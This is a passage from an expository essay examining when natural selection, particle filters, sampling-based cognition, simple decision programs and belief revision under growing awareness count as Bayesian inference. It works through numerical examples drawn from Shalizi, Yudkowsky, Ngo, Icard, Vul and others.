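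Vasylenko and Livnat's simulation uses an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which draws a sample of candidates, selects the better ones, fits a probability distribution to them, and draws the next sample from that distribution. They describe its purpose as pedagogical and say that it doesn't model biological mutation realistically, so it adds no evidence about real genomes. It does show that mutations can depend on a population's history without being directed by the environment. If real mutations work this way, a hidden Markov model with fixed switching probabilities doesn't describe them. In Harper's table each type is a hypothesis, whereas Vasylenko and Livnat treat individuals as examples and the distribution over the whole population as the hypothesis that evolution learns.

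### Small populations and particle filters

Only an infinite population would follow the replicator equation exactly. In the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, the population has a fixed size and is replaced each generation. Each new member copies a parent drawn at random with probability proportional to fitness. After the reading "01", a population of eight should have, on average, four copies of B and two each of C and D. But the probability that no new member copies D is (3/4)^8, or 10 per cent. If D is the program that is running, the population has then lost the right answer even though no data contradicted it. With 80 individuals, the probability is about one in ten billion.

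Types continue to be lost by chance, which biologists call drift, even when the data favour none of those remaining. If a population has eight equally fit individuals, four of type B and two each of types C and D, and there is no mutation, it will eventually become all B half the time, all C a quarter of the time, and all D a quarter of the time. Averaged over many populations, the shares stay equal to the posterior, but each population ends up with a single hypothesis, as if it had drawn one sample from the posterior.

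Particle filters lose hypotheses by the same mechanism. They approximate a probability distribution with a set of weighted random samples, or particles (*Demographic inference from multiple whole genomes using a particle filter*). A common version weights each particle by its likelihood, then draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. If the hidden state can change, the filter also moves each particle at random. Copying particles corresponds to reproduction, and moving them to mutation.

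*Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) equates particle filters with the Wright–Fisher model. Pathiraja and Wacker trace related work back to 1997. *From Bayes to Darwin* (Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same equivalence and simulates how Darwinian evolution could emerge among units selected as a group for inferring the statistics of their environment.

Statisticians can reduce the losses by using more particles. They can also alter the copies at random and use the Metropolis–Hastings rule to accept or reject each change, which restores variety and leaves the posterior unchanged. Biological mutation has no such acceptance step, so it changes the distribution as it restores variety.

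Czégel and colleagues consider where the analogy holds and where it fails, both in what the two processes compute and in how they compute it. They suggest that the frequencies of types in a population optimally encode the environment's regularities for predicting future environments. According to the calculations above, this can be true only if fitness acts as a likelihood, mutation matches the way the environment changes, and the population is large enough to keep rare types.

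### Tournaments and crossover

Many genetic algorithms don't copy candidates in proportion to fitness. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher score. For the noisy reading of "01", A has likelihood 0.09 and the others have 0.81. A wins only if both candidates are A, so its share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, whereas Bayes' rule reduces it to 0.1. If A's likelihood were 0.80, Bayes' rule would leave its share just under 1/2, but the tournament would still reduce it to 1/4 because it uses only the order of the scores. The tournament still fits the replicator equation if A's fitness depends on A's share, but it isn't Bayesian updating on these likelihoods.

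Crossover departs further from Bayes' rule. Suppose each hypothesis has two parts, each 0 or 1, and the data have ruled out 01 and 10, leaving 00 and 11 with half the population each. Parents pair at random, and each child takes each part from either parent with equal probability. On average, one child in eight is 01 and one in eight is 10, so both refuted hypotheses return. Mutation can also bring back refuted hypotheses, but at a fixed rate for each type. With crossover, a 00 parent can have a 01 child only if its mate has a 1 in the second part, so the rate depends on the rest of the population, which a hidden Markov model with fixed switching probabilities can't reproduce.

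### When every hypothesis is wrong

Shalizi used the identity between Bayes' rule and pure selection to work out what Bayesian updating does when all the hypotheses are false and each observation may depend on earlier ones. Each new observation changes the fitnesses, but if each hypothesis has a stable long-run average fitness, selection should favour those with the highest average. He then proved versions of this in ordinary statistical terms.

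Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and a learner considers only the hypotheses that it does so 50 or 80 per cent of the time. If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds in favour of the 80 per cent hypothesis rise by a factor of about 220. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, they have risen by a factor of about 50,000. The learner becomes nearly certain of the 80 per cent hypothesis, which is false but closer to the truth than the other.

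Shalizi measures a hypothesis's error by how fast the KL divergence between it and the truth grows with each observation. Under his conditions, a hypothesis loses posterior probability exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its error and the lowest error available. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest error. That error also limits how far the learner's predictions can remain from the correct ones.

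Good predictions don't require a correct hypothesis. Shalizi's example is a source that prints 1s in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. His hypotheses are Markov chains, each of which predicts the next digit from a fixed number of previous digits. None of them can be right, because predicting the digit after a run of 1s requires knowing whether the run's length so far is odd or even, and a run can be longer than any fixed memory. A longer memory always allows a better approximation, so the posterior keeps shifting toward chains with longer memories. The predictions still converge on the correct probabilities, but the learner always gives "010" some chance of occurring, although the source can never print it.

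When all the hypotheses are wrong, keeping several can help. Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 0.7 and two models predict 0.6 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. Averaging the predictions first gives 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0025. The improvement equals the variance of the two predictions, so averaging helps more when the models' predictions differ more. Selection tends to reduce this diversity as it concentrates on the best models.

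Shalizi's first argument for convergence implied that Bayesian updating always converges on the best hypotheses, which known counterexamples contradict. He explains that he had overlooked the possibility of "bad habits". For example, one hypothesis might encode the first 13,127 observations and predict that they will repeat forever. It fits perfectly until the repetition fails, but by then there is another hypothesis that encodes the first 26,254.

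A hypothesis that has memorized the data has a large advantage until a new observation contradicts it. After 20 coin tosses, a fair-coin hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of about one in a million, while the memorizer gives it probability 1. The memorizer then has the higher posterior probability unless its prior was more than a million times smaller than that of the fair-coin hypothesis. A learner therefore needs a prior that gives very little weight to memorizers, and less to those that have memorized more.

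Shalizi's conditions require the prior weight of the badly behaved hypotheses to shrink exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate more than twice the error rate of the best hypothesis. Because the required rate depends on how wrong the best hypothesis is, a prior that meets these conditions for one source of data may fail them for another, and the learner can't check this by examining the prior alone.

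### Is fitness a likelihood?

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that natural selection is Bayesian inference, not just similar to it. He defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update, and selection changes frequencies in a population by Bayes' rule. One of his illustrations is a device that Galton showed to the Royal Society in 1877. Beads representing the parents' traits fall from the top compartment past a partition cut to the shape of the fitness curve. The partition removes some beads, and the rest collect below as the next generation. Statisticians now use the device to demonstrate Bayes' theorem, with the curve as the likelihood.

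Others accept the shared equation but draw weaker conclusions from it. Campbell quotes the biologist Steven Frank, who wrote that the analogy has never "developed into a coherent framework that has contributed significantly to understanding selection". Shalizi, who doesn't regard Bayes' rule as an ideal of rationality, claims only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. Iacovacci stresses that a system can follow the equation without performing inference, as many systems that grow in proportion to their size do. For example, four savings accounts with different interest rates change their shares of the total according to the same equation. Shalizi also notes that all but one of his main results would still hold if the weights were multiplied according to a measure of error not based on probability, as long as the average error settles down in the long run.

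The disagreement is about whether a fitness is the probability that some hypothesis assigns to the data. A fitness above 1 does not by itself rule this out. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) writes fitness as a likelihood times a factor that depends only on the environment, and this factor cancels because it is the same for every type. Suppose one type leaves three offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, and another type does the reverse. Dividing by four gives likelihoods of 3/4 and 1/4, as if the first type had predicted a wet year with probability 3/4 and the second had predicted a dry year with the same probability.

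Now suppose one type leaves three offspring in either kind of year and the other leaves one. If wet and dry are the only possibilities, no two hypotheses correspond to these types. Each hypothesis's probabilities must sum to 1, so one hypothesis can't give every outcome three times the probability that the other gives it. The first type is just better at reproducing. A defender of the Bayesian description could add a third kind of year that never occurs. The first type's probabilities could then be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the second's 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. Adding imaginary outcomes like this can turn any finite table of fitnesses into likelihoods, but the Bayesian description then applies whether or not success had anything to do with prediction.

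Describing natural selection as Bayesian inference is more informative when reproduction depends on prediction. Raab and colleagues identify Bayesian inference with the special case in which hypotheses compete by predicting actual observations. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a population of organisms that live by extracting work from a physical system whose states vary. When the population's implicit probabilities for those states follow Bayes' rule, an organism's growth rate relative to the population matches its efficiency at extracting work, divided by the temperature. Determining whether real organisms resemble this model requires empirical evidence, because the replicator equation takes fitnesses as given.

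## What it takes for a process to count as Bayesian

A search process might count as Bayesian because it computes posteriors, because its outputs follow the posterior, or just because it responds to evidence in the right direction. Rejection sampling draws from the posterior without computing it, while a breeding population's outputs follow the posterior only under special conditions. The claim that every successful mind is Bayesian relies on the third standard, which is the loosest. The best-known argument for that claim starts from physics.

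### From true beliefs to Bayesian structure

Yudkowsky's argument in his 2008 essay on Bayes-structure at Read the Sequences begins with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a mind starts with no information about a system and can later reliably tell which of 1,024 equally likely arrangements the system is in, it has gained ten bits of information about the system.

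The next premise is that the ten bits can't have come from nothing. Someone who knows where the molecules of a gas are and how fast they move can turn its heat into work, so gaining information without evidence would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky compares forming true beliefs without evidence to hot water turning itself into ice cubes and electricity. The mind must therefore have encountered some evidence and processed at least part of it in the direction Bayes' rule requires. He concludes that the mind contains "at least one process with a sort-of Bayesian structure somewhere". He extends this to every part of a mind that helps it find the truth, though the structure may be visible only when the surrounding parts are included.

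The early steps of the argument hold, with two qualifications. First, the premise applies only to beliefs that are reliably true. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, even though the coin carries no information about the answers. If a marker checks thousands of random answer sheets and keeps a perfect one, the information comes from the marking. Second, an animal may be born with knowledge. The evidence then acted on its ancestors, and the process to examine is natural selection, which matches Bayes' rule only in some cases. So the argument implies that a Bayesian step occurred somewhere in the history of a belief, but that step may have happened outside the mind that holds it.

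The last step is weaker, because Bayes' rule fixes the size of a change in belief as well as its direction. In the earlier example with flipped digits, the reading "01" should multiply the odds of B against A by nine. A learner that doubled a hypothesis's odds whenever evidence favoured it, however strongly, would always change its beliefs in the right direction and would gain information. The argument does not rule out this learner. It establishes that a working mind is sensitive to evidence, which most rivals of Bayesianism also accept.

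### A thermostat, a table and a single guess

Suppose a room is cold half the time, and its thermostat, which reads "cold" or "warm", is right nine times in ten. Each reading carries about half a bit of information about whether the room is cold. When the thermostat reads "cold", Bayes' rule gives a 90 per cent chance that the room is cold, and the thermostat turns on the heating.

Now move it to a house that is cold one day in a hundred. False readings of "cold" outnumber true ones by eleven to one, so the same reading leaves only a one-in-twelve chance that the room is cold. The thermostat turns on the heating exactly as before. It responds to evidence, but it has nothing that works as a prior. (Its maker may have chosen the setting with ordinary houses in mind, in which case the prior was the maker's.)

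A lookup table is harder to classify. For the four-program language, a table of 30 rows could list the posteriors for every string of up to four digits. The row for "01" would give 1/2 for B and 1/4 each for C and D. These answers are exact and depend on the priors, but looking them up involves no multiplication. Whether the table computes posteriors depends on whether we count the work of filling it in. A bounded agent could use such a table only for short strings, because a table for strings of up to 100 digits needs about 2.5 × 10^30 rows.

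The third case is learning by enumeration, which keeps one surviving guess. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* uses such a search as a comparison model, listing programs roughly from shortest to longest. If the list runs strictly from highest prior to lowest and every likelihood is 0 or 1, the first program that fits the data has the highest posterior. The paper's search lists programs in bands, each covering a 4.5-fold range of prior probability, so its guess could be up to 4.5 times less probable than the best one.

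The order of the four programs makes a large difference. If they are listed as D, C, B, A, the search returns D after "01" instead of B, although D's posterior is only half of B's. Either order counts as Bayesian in the loose sense. Yudkowsky concedes that merely knowing that a form of thinking is Bayesian doesn't help much. He writes that "you have nothing but a password" without the details of how it is Bayesian.

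### Whether the ideal is worth approaching

On his blog, Shalizi denies that Bayes' rule is essential to rationality. He calls it "not even a regulative ideal", meaning that we shouldn't aim for it even as an unreachable standard. In his view, most modern statisticians who use Bayesian methods use priors for regularization, not to make anyone's beliefs coherent. They accept some systematic error in return for estimates that vary less from one sample to the next.

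Suppose a coin lands heads three times out of three. If we estimate its chance of heads by matching the data, we conclude that it always lands heads. A Bayesian who began with every bias equally probable gives the next toss a 4/5 chance of heads. After 300 heads out of 300, the Bayesian's figure is 301/302, because the prior matters less as data accumulate. Non-Bayesian curve-fitting methods can produce the same effect by penalizing complicated curves and relaxing the penalty as the sample grows.

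Shalizi also questions whether Bayesian learning is guaranteed to reach the truth. The probabilist Joseph Doob proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner gives zero prior probability to failing to converge on the truth. Shalizi points out that this only means the learner is sure it will succeed. David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed that a badly chosen prior can make the posterior settle on the wrong model, even with independent data from an unchanging source. Every proof of Bayesian convergence that Shalizi knows of requires that some non-Bayesian method also converges.

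A Bayesian can reply that a penalty on complicated curves acts as a prior and works well when that prior suits the world. This is often true, but the trade-off between systematic error and variability explains the same success without appeal to belief, so the success doesn't favour either side. The convergence results are more damaging to the Bayesian view. A Bayesian can blame the failures they show on the prior, but then the ideal must include a good prior as well as Bayes' rule, which doesn't supply one.

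The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a different objection in *Against strong bayesianism*. He accepts Bayesian statistics, but denies that studying an ideal Bayesian reasoner teaches us much about less capable ones. He compares the ideal to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine that consists of a gigantic lookup table. Ngo imagines a version that stores the best action for every sequence of inputs lasting less than a million years. It would behave perfectly for that long without doing anything like thinking, and studying it would teach us little about how to build a thinking machine. An ideal Bayesian that considers all computable hypotheses simulates every possible universe, which Ngo also considers a different kind of activity from reasoning.

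Ngo then has a literal-minded character, Alice, try to become more Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian has already used all its old evidence, so Alice proposes never to reconsider hers. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she proposes to spend time on evil demons. It also gains nothing by making predictions in advance, so she proposes to stop testing her ideas that way. Each time, her Bayesian friend Bob has to tell her not to copy the ideal. This leaves advice such as starting from base rates and revising beliefs often, and Ngo thinks each piece should be judged on its own merits.

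One reader of *Against strong bayesianism* responded by comparing the Bayesian ideal to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. The Carnot equations alone won't improve a car engine, but they give an engineer a target. Similarly, people can take a rule of thumb, such as preferring simple hypotheses, from a theory they could never carry out. The analogy shows that an ideal can be useful even when it is out of reach. But it doesn't show which features of the ideal a limited reasoner should copy, and Alice's mistakes come from copying the wrong ones.

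Another reader described fixing a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The program multiplied a prior by a measure of the evidence, but the calculation was scattered over many files and nobody at the company knew that the program did this. After piecing it together, he noticed two fitted exponents that he saw no reason to make different. Using different exponents had seemed to improve the results only because some test data had leaked into the training data. He corrected the evaluation, made the exponents equal, and got better performance. This is one person's account, and it shows that the theory can help to debug a program that already uses priors and likelihoods, but Ngo's doubt is about reasoners that don't perform a Bayesian calculation.

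### Dispositions to sample as degrees of belief

The second standard, that outputs follow the posterior, raises the question of whether an agent can have a degree of belief without storing it as a number. A sealed box that names program B on half its runs does not store the number 1/2. Icard argues in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* that, in the right setting, the tendency to produce B half the time can itself be a degree of belief.

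According to Icard, a subjective probability should capture how plausible the possibilities look to the agent, respond in some way to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide action. A roulette wheel has stable output probabilities but meets none of these conditions. A person's internal model of some part of the world could meet them if its outputs feed into what the person predicts and does.

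His example is a network with five units, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Each pair of units has a weight, positive if the two things tend to occur in the same room and negative if they don't. The network repeatedly picks a unit at random and switches it on with probability 1/(1 + e^-n), where n is the sum of its weights to the units that are already on. After enough steps, the units that are on describe a random room. To sample rooms with a window and a lamp, we hold those two units on and keep updating the others.

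With Icard's weights, a chair then turns up 81 per cent of the time. If a stove and a sink are held on instead, it turns up 24 per cent of the time. Ten weights determine the probabilities of all 32 combinations of objects and the 80 conditional probabilities one might ask about. This answers an old objection that a mind couldn't store so many numbers.

An agent can draw a few samples and choose the action that does best across them. If it only has to decide which answer is right, it gives the one that came up most often. With one sample, or with two and a coin toss to break ties, it gives each answer exactly as often as its model produces it.

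Icard separates two claims that people often conflate under the name of Bayesian psychology: that coherent probabilities can describe mental states, and that learning consists of updating those probabilities by Bayes' rule. His account relies on a version of the first claim and much less on the second. Sampling propensities obey the laws of probability automatically, because they are real tendencies of a physical process, but new evidence could change them in a way that doesn't follow Bayes' rule. So an agent could have degrees of belief in Icard's sense without being a Bayesian updater.

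Icard himself raises several difficulties. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately imagine a bite, even where dangerous snakes are rare. Lieder and colleagues model this as the mind oversampling extreme outcomes because they matter so much. They estimate that someone deciding whether to text while driving would need 700 million samples at the true frequencies to have an even chance of imagining a disaster. Icard suggests that the hiker's inflated propensity to imagine a bite may be the hiker's degree of belief, since it guides what the hiker does. But a mind might also correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does, by giving each extreme outcome less weight in the decision. The belief would then be the corrected probability, which we couldn't infer just from how often the hiker imagines a bite.

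Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths, in *Evolution in Mind*, show why it matters which distribution a process samples. They treat creative thinking as a Metropolis–Hastings search, which proposes an idea and keeps or drops it depending on how useful it is compared with the current one. Such a search on a network of word meanings reproduced many features of how people look for a word that links "surprise", "line" and "birthday" (the answer is "party"). Statisticians use this algorithm to sample posteriors, but here how often an idea is sampled reflects its usefulness, which need not be the probability that anything is true.

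### Groups that match the posterior

In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to those of a Bayesian who knew the real distribution of baking times. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that such results are averages over many people. They could explain the data by assuming that each person drew on only two samples. They considered this a different kind of account from a Bayesian one, though they would still have called a model Bayesian if it needed 20 samples per person.

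In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) accept that people use only a few samples and defend the Bayesian description. Their clearest case is a reanalysis of data from more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories, A and B. The share of people who put a new object in A closely matched the predictions of a Bayesian model that averaged over all possible sorting rules. But the model was bad at predicting each person's full set of answers for the seven test objects. Those sets looked as if each person had adopted one or a few rules, with more people adopting the more probable ones.

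Sets of answers can separate the two explanations. Suppose there are only two rules, equally probable, one putting all seven objects in A and the other putting them all in B. A person who picks a rule and sticks to it answers A seven times with probability 1/2. A person who makes a fresh choice for each object does so with probability 1/128. The answer for any single object can't tell the two people apart, since both answer A half the time.

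A group's answers could also match the posterior if each member had a different fixed opinion. Asking the same person twice helps to test this. Icard describes a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler in which the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart than when they came on the same day. So the same person's answers vary, and their errors are partly independent. But random slips around a single fixed opinion would also produce this result, so it is weak evidence that the answers come from a posterior.

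Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, proposed a method in which a learner keeps its hypothesis until the data contradict it, then draws a new one from the current posterior. Suppose 800 learners draw their first guesses from the prior over the four programs, so that 400 hold A, 200 hold B, and 100 each hold C and D. The reading "01" refutes A. The 400 learners who held it redraw, and on average 200 choose B and 100 each choose C and D. B now has 400 learners and C and D have 200 each, in proportion to the posterior, although half the learners kept their original guesses.

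The same result holds for noisy data if each learner keeps its guess with probability equal to the likelihood of the new observation under that guess, and otherwise redraws from the posterior. The learners who keep their guesses are distributed in proportion to prior times likelihood, which is proportional to the posterior, so both groups follow the posterior.

The method can be detected in individual behaviour because learners who use it tend to keep their current hypothesis. A learner who begins with D is certain to keep it after "01", whereas one who drew a new hypothesis from the posterior would choose D only a quarter of the time. Bonawitz and colleagues tested adults and preschool children for this tendency. In one task, red and yellow blocks could light each other up on contact, with 16 possible sets of rules. In another, red blocks set off a machine five times in six, green blocks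 three times in six, and blue blocks once in six. Participants watched a block that had lost its colour and guessed the colour again after each trial. If the three colours are equally probable at first and the machine goes off, their posteriors are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Under this method, a learner guessing red should then keep the guess with probability 5/6, and one guessing blue with probability 1/6.

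Bonawitz and colleagues found that the behaviour of both age groups was consistent with the method. In the first task they estimated the prior from the participants' own opening guesses, so a match there is evidence about how people revise their beliefs, but not about whether their initial beliefs are sensible. The method also doesn't specify how to do its hardest step, which is drawing from the posterior when a guess fails. A learner could do this by rejection sampling against all the data so far, for example.

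### The cost of thinking longer

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks objected in 2011 that matching the posterior isn't the same as choosing the best answer. After "01", for example, someone who always names B is right more often than someone who names a program drawn from the posterior. On this view, people who match the posterior in experiments are failing to do what Bayesian decision theory recommends.

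Vul and colleagues reply that sampling takes time. They consider an agent that makes many choices between two answers, draws some samples for each choice, and picks the majority answer. If the probability of the first answer is uniformly distributed across choices, guessing at random is right half the time, using one sample is right two-thirds of the time, and using the full posterior would be right only three-quarters of the time. The first sample thus provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

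Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, and the unit of time is the time it takes to draw one sample. The table compares actions that take 5 units with actions that take 20.

| Samples per choice | Right answers | Average points per choice | Points per 100 units, action takes 5 | Points per 100 units, action takes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
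| 3 | 70.0% | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.43 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Vul and colleagues find that with these payoffs the agent earns most by taking a single sample before acting whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. Stopping early when the first few samples agree makes little difference to how many samples are worth taking.

This answers the objection for an agent that has many decisions to make and is paid by results. It is less convincing for a single important choice, where an hour's thought may cost almost nothing by comparison. People do seem to adjust. According to Icard, Vul and colleagues found that, over several decades of experiments, behaviour fitted a larger number of samples when the stakes were higher. Sometimes people don't match at all. If a die has five red faces and one green, almost everyone asked to guess a single roll says red. Someone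 who drew one sample would say green one time in six, and someone who took the majority of three would still do so about one time in fourteen. (Icard puts the last figure at one in 54, but the chance of at least two greens in three draws is 2/27.)

The reply based on sampling time also proves less about Bayesian thinking than it may seem to. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two equally likely options. An action and a sample take one second each, right answers earn a dollar, and wrong answers cost nothing. In 100 seconds, an agent that guesses at random makes 100 choices and earns $50 on average. One that takes a single sample before each choice makes 50 choices, so it could earn $50 only by never being wrong. The best policy here is to ignore the evidence. The same calculation about time can therefore justify taking a posterior sample in one situation and guessing blindly in another.

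### A census of small programs

The experiments compare people with a Bayesian model that the researchers chose in advance, so they can't show how many other methods would have done well. Ma and Hermundstad counted the alternatives for one task in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (2024). An animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. One gives a reward 55 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, and after each choice there is a 5 per cent chance that the two probabilities swap.

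The best strategy here is Bayesian. It tracks the probability that each port is the better one and always visits the port more likely to be better. A reward multiplies the odds in favour of the current port by 11, while a failure roughly halves them. An animal that had no preference and then won at the left port should stay through two failures there and leave after the third. Following the strategy exactly requires storing probabilities with unlimited precision.

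Ma and Hermundstad listed every distinct program with two to five internal states. Each state specifies a port, and the program moves between states according to whether the last visit was rewarded. The best two-state program stays after a reward and switches after a failure. It is rewarded on about 38 per cent of visits, compared with 30 per cent for random choice. A four-state program can have a "sure" and an "unsure" state for each port and switch ports only after a failure in an unsure state, which raises the figure to about 43 per cent. Its states form a line from "sure of left" to "sure of right", like a Bayesian's belief rounded to four values.

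Of the 268,536 programs in the list, 4,230 do better than the best two-state program. Only 58 of these have a structure that comes from rounding off the Bayesian strategy in this way. The proportion shrinks as the programs get larger, although a program with unlimited states can reproduce the Bayesian strategy exactly.

The count depends partly on the reward rates Ma and Hermundstad chose, which left a wide gap between the two-state program and the optimum. In more changeable environments the gap is small, leaving little room for other good programs. The threshold is also modest, so the count doesn't measure what share of the very best programs are Bayesian in structure. Programs with different structures can also behave alike. Most of the good programs were hard to tell apart by their sequences of choices, and only about one in eight was both distinctive among the good programs and clearly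 different from the Bayesian ones.

All 4,230 programs are Bayesian in the loose sense. A program that ignored its rewards would win 30 per cent of the time whatever it did, so any program that beats 38 per cent must have states that carry information about which port is better. Yudkowsky's argument correctly predicts that the information is there, but it doesn't predict that in 4,172 of the programs the states don't correspond to degrees of confidence.

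## Where new hypotheses come from

Ma and Hermundstad could count the good programs for their task because they had first listed every program with two to five states. Bayesian updating also needs a list, because it only moves probability among the hypotheses on it. A theory that nobody has listed gets no probability, however well it would fit the data.

### A prior of zero stays at zero

If the prior of H is 0, Bayes' rule gives

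P(H | E) = 0 × P(E | H) / P(E) = 0

whatever the likelihood, and the next update starts from 0 again. Suppose someone who knows only the four programs A, B, C and D is watching a fifth, which prints "0100". The second digit rules out A, the third rules out C and D, and the fourth rules out B. P(E) is then 0, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. If digits can be flipped on the way, nothing is ever ruled out, and the observer goes on dividing belief among four wrong programs.

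Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) cites Chihara (1987) and Earman (1992) on the problem, which is closely tied to a puzzle Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count facts they already knew in favour of a new theory, but updating on a known fact changes nothing, because its probability is already 1.

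### Reserving probability for "something else"

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above", and give it some of the prior. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) has an example on which to try this. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20 per cent in a dirty one. All five tests are positive. This has a likelihood of 0.01^5, or 10^-10, for a clean kitchen and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for a dirty one. If the two were equally probable beforehand, "dirty" is now 3.2 million times as probable as "clean". But five positives would be very surprising even in a dirty kitchen, and she starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything.

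Suppose she had begun with 45 per cent on each kind of kitchen and 10 per cent on "something else". To update, she needs the likelihood of five positives given "something else", and the result depends heavily on the value she picks.

| Assumed likelihood under "something else" | Posterior of "dirty" | Posterior of "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| 1/32 (as if each test were a coin toss) | 4.4% | 95.6% |
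| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The idea of "something else" doesn't determine which row is right. She can still compare "dirty" with "clean", but she can't tell whether the kitchen is probably dirty.

Now she spells out the contamination theory and gives it half of the reserve, a step Earman calls "shaving off". The theory has a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 1, so it is about 350 times as probable as "dirty". Its posterior could still be anywhere from 49.9 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the likelihood of the data under the rest of the reserve. If she had earlier settled on 1/32 as the likelihood under the whole reserve, that figure would be impossible, because half of the reserve has a likelihood of 1 and so the average can't be less than 1/2.

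Earman also worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller prior probabilities. If each theory takes half of the probability that remains, the tenth starts with about 0.01 per cent.

### Keeping the old ratios

Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this into open-minded Bayesianism. In the version they prefer, the inspector normally works as if the truth were on her list, and all her probabilities are conditional on that. When she thinks of a new theory, she gives it the prior it would have had before the tests, scales down the old priors by a common factor, and recalculates all the probabilities from the old evidence. If all three theories have equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Without any new tests, the probability of "dirty" falls from nearly 100 per cent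 to about 0.03 per cent.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the result is only a comparison among the theories on the list. That may be enough for choosing which theory to investigate, but it is less satisfactory for an inspector deciding whether to close the restaurant, because she has to act as if her list were complete.

A rule from economics also uses a common factor. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose that when people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone wondering what film the local cinema is showing. If she thinks a German film is twice as likely as a French one, and then realizes that the film could be a drama as well as a thriller or a comedy, she should still think German is twice as likely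 as French. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility gets, and they add an assumption that restricts it further. For example, if she realizes that the film might also be Italian, the rule allows her to give German, French and Italian probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, or of 2, 1 and 97 per cent.

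Steele and Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that rationality doesn't always require keeping the ratios. The inspector's case can be turned into one. Suppose she now considers that the strips may be contaminated, and gives this a 1 per cent chance whether the kitchen is clean or dirty. Nearly all the probability of five positives then comes from contaminated strips, which are no evidence about the kitchen, so she is right to let the ratio of "dirty" to "clean" drop from 3.2 million to 1.03.

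A defender of the rule can correctly answer that the inspector should have kept a different ratio, the one between "dirty, with working strips" and "clean, with working strips", which is still 3.2 million. This is why the rule works for Wenmackers and Romeijn, whose hypotheses are complete assignments of probability to the test results. But until the inspector thought of contamination, she didn't know that her idea of a clean kitchen included working strips. Steele and Stefánsson's diagnosis is similar. Becoming aware of something new can change how a person understands the old propositions, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) draws on other counterexamples, due to Mahtani, and separates two steps. A person first revises the set of possibilities and only then extends the probabilities to it.

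People may also doubt their old probabilities. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) describes an agent that has several priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the one it trusts most. The agent revises each prior by the ratio rule, but becoming aware of a new event can change which prior it trusts most. To an outside observer, the ratios then seem to change suddenly.

### An endless supply of new theories

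If a Bayesian's fixed list of theories includes the true one, its predictions are guaranteed, with probability 1, to approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether open-minded Bayesians keep this guarantee once someone has proposed the true theory. They do if new theories eventually stop arriving, because the list is then fixed, but they can lose the guarantee if new theories never stop.

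Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the learner already has that hypothesis. Every so often someone proposes a new theory under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the learner gives it a posterior of 20 per cent. Even if the learner puts the other 80 per cent on the true hypothesis, its forecast of tails rises from 10 per cent to 28, and this error can recur forever.

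Limiting the total prior available to new hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. The hypotheses that memorize past data, which troubled Shalizi, can arrive one at a time. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, a memorizer's likelihood is about a million times that of the true hypothesis, so even with a prior only a thousandth as large, it is about a thousand times as probable. If it gives heads an 80 per cent chance on the next toss, the learner gives heads very nearly the same chance. The memorizer's advantage fades as its later predictions fail, but by then another can be introduced. In the simplest version, each new memorizer has half the prior of the last, and they keep misleading the learner if each wait is one toss longer than the one before.

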